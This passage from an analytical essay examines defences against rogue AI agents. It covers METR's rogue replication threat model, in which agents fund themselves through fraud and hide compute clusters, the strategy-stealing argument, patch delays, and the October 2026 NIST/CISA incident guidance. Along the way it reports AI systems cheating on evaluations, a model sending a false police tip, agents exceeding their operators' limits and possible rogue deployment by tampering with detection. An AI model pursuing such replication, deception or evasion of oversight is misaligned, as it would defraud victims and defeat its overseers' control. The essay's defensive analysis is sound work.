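METR returned to the subject in November 2024 with *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. In its opening, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, METR reports finding no decisive barriers to rogue agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or millions of people. METR had expected these agents to struggle to earn money, but came to think that even fairly weak ones could make a lot from crime, such as *business email compromise*, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to obtain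 a payment. Agents that captured 5% of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR had also expected them to have trouble getting chips without a legitimate business, but they could buy retail hardware or sign contracts through shell companies.

At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, $200 million a year would rent about 11,400 H100s, or less than 0.1% of the world total. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary, METR's researchers disagreed about whether minimally capable agents would get past 10,000 H100 equivalents, a scale they considered dangerous. According to the same summary, it would probably be impractical for authorities to find and shut down hidden clusters run by agents with expert security skills.

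METR's argument is about what is possible and doesn't depend on any particular speed. The income comes from many small frauds, so the argument would hold even if sudden gains never happened. A single large theft would shorten the earning stage, but it would also give defenders a reason to start looking for hidden clusters, which are safest when nobody is looking.

People debating rogue replication online have mostly questioned whether rogue AIs could turn money into chips. One argued that the crimes are hard to stop, but that paying for computing power is relatively easy to stop and agents become easier to detect as they do more work. Another thought it might be quite hard to shut down every rogue AI, but expected the world to keep them away from most of the chip supply. Together, these positions describe a nuisance that defenders can contain but not eliminate. Sudden resource gains matter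 more in that situation, because each surviving group of agents is another chance for one to happen.

METR has prioritized tests of general autonomy over a separate test threshold for rogue replication, according to an automated summary on PulseAugur, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites an estimate that replication requires the ability to complete tasks that take people weeks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports, citing METR, that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, models would reach the same success rate on 40-hour tasks around the start of 2027. But a model that completes half of those software tasks might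 still be unable to run a criminal business for months without making a fatal mistake.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

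Christiano applied the idea to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, a group of humans with similar resources has one that would gain about as much. Suppose the AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. If the humans form 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans as a whole would keep about 99%.

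The argument requires only that an equally good strategy be available to the humans, who don't have to watch the AI and imitate it. It therefore applies whether gains are slow or sudden, provided that each human group is equally able to make them. Christiano's essay also lists ways the assumption could fail.

In the discussion below the essay, critics questioned whether humans could use every strategy an AI could. An AI that takes only actions its owner can understand might be unable to use a plan too subtle for the owner to follow, a limit an unaligned AI would not have.

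*Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, a forum comment, describes a game in which copying fails for a different reason. Player A values winning at 3, a win for B at 2 and a disaster in which both lose at 0. Player B values its own win at 3 and everything else at 0. Each player in turn can pass, surrender, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of disaster. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

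B presses if it gets the chance, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than the 1.5 it expects from passing. A can predict this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders, even though it moves first and has the same button. The symmetry argument fails because it assumes the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, and here the total depends on who wins and whether there is a disaster.

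A defender that cares what happens to the world is in a similar position to A. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines extreme responses to a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, including shutting down the internet and detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude to destroy electronics. A defender might reasonably tolerate a large theft rather than use either, and an attacker could exploit that reluctance.

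*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts from the idea that humanity has all the power now. Humanity can lose that power only by giving some up irreversibly, and since it presumably doesn't want to, it would have to make a mistake. By this reasoning, a stolen key that its owner cancels within the hour takes almost no power from humanity, while a theft that nobody can reverse is a permanent loss.

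### Copying a theft

A theft moves resources from one owner to another, so the victim can't make up the loss by copying it. In Christiano's example of 99 groups and one AI, suppose the AI robs one group and each group copies it by robbing another player at random. On average, one of the 99 copied thefts hits the AI and 98 hit other human groups. The AI loses about as much as it gains, so the symmetry holds in theory. But the humans have spent most of their effort robbing each other, and victims of a break-in usually lose more than the thief gains.

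The groups could agree to rob only the AI, which would work if they could find it and it had something worth taking. But an attacker hides its foothold, while banks, exchanges and software companies are easy to locate. A participant in another forum discussion of strategy-stealing made the same point, that humanity could respond to a rogue AI's surprise attack by overwhelming the AI, but only if humanity knew it existed. When an attacker starts with 150 chips, taking all of them also adds practically nothing to what the majority already has.

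The majority can copy the work an attacker does before a theft. With many more searchers, it can look for the same weak points in its own systems and close them first.

### Finding flaws first and fixing them late

AI systems have become useful for this search. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA reported that the finalists found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, and also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Contest conditions are easier than a company's complex network, but newer models would presumably do better.

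A software fix protects only the people who install it. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that companies fully fixed only about 54% of the known flaws it examined in equipment at the edge of their networks, such as the devices that let staff log in remotely, during the year. The median time to fix them was 32 days.

The delay can matter more than the search. In this example, an attacker would take 12 months on average to find a particular flaw, and defenders search 99 times as fast.

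| Defenders' situation | Chance the attacker finds the flaw before the fix is in place |
|---|---|
| Fixes take effect immediately | 1% |
| Fixes take one month | 8.9% |
| Fixes take one month, with twice the searching | 8.5% |
| Fixes take half a month | 5.0% |

Doubling an already huge search effort barely reduces the risk, but halving the time it takes to install fixes removes almost half of it. The delay is probably worse in practice than in the table, because attackers can study a published fix to learn which flaw it repairs.

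Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) examines how the balance between attackers and defenders changes when both invest more. In their simple models of invasions and software attacks, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

In a simplified case, a program has 1,000 flaws, and the attacker and defender search independently and each find the same share of them. The attacker can use only flaws that the defender has missed.

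| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker has found |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90 |
| 50% | 250 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 99% | about 10 |

If AI multiplied everyone's effort, it could therefore make software more dangerous for a while and safer later. The turning point depends on the supply of flaws being fixed, but companies keep writing new code. One of the ten flaws left in the last row might also be in a program that thousands of companies use. The attackers who compromised XZ Utils and Safe started by winning a maintainer's trust or tricking a developer, not from an unrepaired flaw, and searching the code would not have prevented that.

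### Where size helps and where it hurts

A larger defender has many people who might notice an attack and many places to block one. The companies that own most AI computing power can refuse to rent it to an attacker. Issuers can cancel stolen keys and freeze some stolen digital currencies. After one SolarWinds victim found the malicious code, a kill switch could cut off the attackers' access at thousands of others.

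But many victims may not notice a break-in. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published the results of two exercises in which its staff played the attackers (Bennet, 2026, *CISA Publishes Critical Infrastructure Red Team Findings*). At the first organisation, CISA's team took over several workstations and moved on to other systems without the security staff flagging the activity. At the second, the staff caught and isolated the first intrusion. The testers then had to start from access they were assumed to have gained, and the staff intercepted part of that attempt too. Both organisations had asked for the test, so they may be more careful than most.

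If a tainted update reaches two organisations, staff at one could warn the other. When a thief robs a single exchange, no other organisation has the chance to give a warning. A defender's size therefore helps most against attacks that spread and least against a theft from one rich target, where only the target's own security matters until the money is gone.

Large organisations are also more attractive targets, as Wheatley and colleagues' breach data suggested, and harder to clean up. CISA's experience in 2026 shows how size can slow recovery. In May the agency learned that keys to its cloud systems were in a public code repository. *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a GitGuardian researcher had found them, but nine emails went unanswered and the warning reached CISA only through a reporter. CISA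 had no plan for such a leak and had to write one during the response. Replacing the keys took longer than expected because its systems were complex and connected to those of federal and industry partners. *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the agency replaced every administrator credential in all its environments.

A large defender may also depend on a few shared suppliers, as Bybit's signers all did on Safe, in which case its many parts can fail together. The majority is also made up of separate organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that once a rogue population has spread across systems with different owners, no single party has the authority to shut it down everywhere. AI systems also run on many computers, so unplugging one machine would not stop them, according to Axios' *The scramble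 to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

Perhaps the largest gain from a single break-in would be inside the AI companies. METR has examined whether current models could start a "rogue deployment" there, meaning copies that run without permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes agents that routinely tried to cheat on METR's hardest tests, often flagrantly. A model already running on its developer's machines wouldn't have to earn money or rent chips. If it could tamper with the systems meant to detect it, it would benefit from the developer's size, because the developer would go on buying chips.

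### Four quantities to measure

Growth is still worth tracking, since it determines what happens between jumps. A defender should also know three things about its own systems.

A defender can find the largest asset that one action can reach by asking, for each key, account and supplier, how much a thief could take before needing another approval. An exchange might keep $1 billion in one wallet with a 2% chance of theft each year, an average loss of $20 million a year. Splitting the money equally among 20 wallets with separate keys and suppliers, each with the same 2% chance, leaves that average unchanged. The chance of at least one theft each year rises to about 33%, but the most that one theft can take falls to $50 million.

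A thief with $50,000 who steals $50 million still gains a thousandfold. Limiting the gain to a hundredfold would take 200 wallets of $5 million each. For the attacker with 150 H100s, $50 million would cover about 19 years of running costs. Defenders therefore need the tightest limits against the smallest attackers.

Spending caps apply the same idea to computing power. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests limiting the number of agents, their resources and their total spending. A key capped at $10,000 a month pays for about seven H100s at $2 an hour, so a thief would need around 20 such keys to match the 150-chip attacker. Caps can also block legitimate customers who need more capacity at short notice, so owners will be tempted to set them high.

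**Time to reversal.** The time defenders take to reverse a loss should be measured from when the attacker gets in, not from when the owner notices. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports some recent delays. One of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to Philadelphia police, and the company didn't detect it for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and Google took roughly four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model. These are different kinds of delay, so they can't be averaged. If an attacker needs ten days on average to make a gain permanent and defenders need 72 to reverse it, the race formula from the growth models gives the attacker an 88% chance of keeping it.

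Working out who is behind an attack can add to the delay. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a simulation of a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, the participants playing senior US officials needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. A defender can cancel a key before knowing who is responsible.

After an incident, the defender counts the ways back in that it has found and estimates how many it has missed. If an attacker left 20 copied keys and hidden accounts, and the clean-up has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, it has only a 12% chance of finding them all. If the chance for each is 99%, the chance of finding them all rises to 82%. The defender can roughly estimate the chance of finding each one by planting test keys beforehand and checking how many the response team finds.

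Robert Saul manages a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents. In slides for a May 2026 workshop held by the US standards agency NIST, Saul (2026) recommends that companies list in advance every key and account an AI system uses, and every service that trusts another. He also recommends working out beforehand what they can isolate without stopping their business. Without that information, a defender may shut down far more than it has to. Japan's AI Safety Institute identifies this as a risk when nobody can tell how far an AI incident has spread.

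### The October 2026 guidance

On 16 October 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The document calls these "super intelligence" agents because an executive order tells agencies to use that term instead of "AI", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices cover cases in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator set.

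National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends that operators give agents only the access their task requires, use disposable infrastructure, and restrict network connections to an approved list. These steps reduce what an agent can reach in one action. After an incident, operators should cancel every credential the agent accessed, rebuild the affected systems, and close any hidden ways back in, so that fewer footholds survive. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

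The operators should also pause similar agents and investigate them. In the growth model, ten footholds did no better than one if finding any of them led to the removal of all ten, and pausing similar agents is meant to bring operators closer to that case. But operators can pause only the agents they find, and OpenAI had difficulty finding them in July.

The practices also ask companies to report near misses, much as Wheatley and colleagues suggested, but reporting is voluntary. The most careful companies will probably submit the most reports.

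National Law Review's account includes no numerical targets, such as a maximum time to cancel a stolen key. It would be hard to set one that suited every company, but a company could follow all ten practices and still take weeks to reverse a theft. NIST later reported on the May workshop, where participants warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to several connected services (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*) and that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

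The guidance is mainly for developers, but the outside victims of AI agents include organisations that develop no AI. In the TechRadar article, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. None of those victims was training or testing such an agent at the time. Mitiga would benefit if potential victims bought more protection, but the guidance does have this gap. CISA and its partners issued separate guidance in May for companies that use AI agents, according to a notice from CISA (2026), but an agent can also attack an organisation that doesn't use any.

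The author also notes that the list of things to monitor leaves out the keys and login permissions through which agents act. An outside victim could monitor these itself, and would have to cancel them. The document's definition excludes agents acting on an attacker's hidden instructions because it counts those actions as instructed, but a stolen key gives a thief the same access whether or not the agent was instructed.

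Congress is considering a bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. If the deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, as it does under many reporting rules, it would not have shortened the 72 days that the false police tip went unnoticed.
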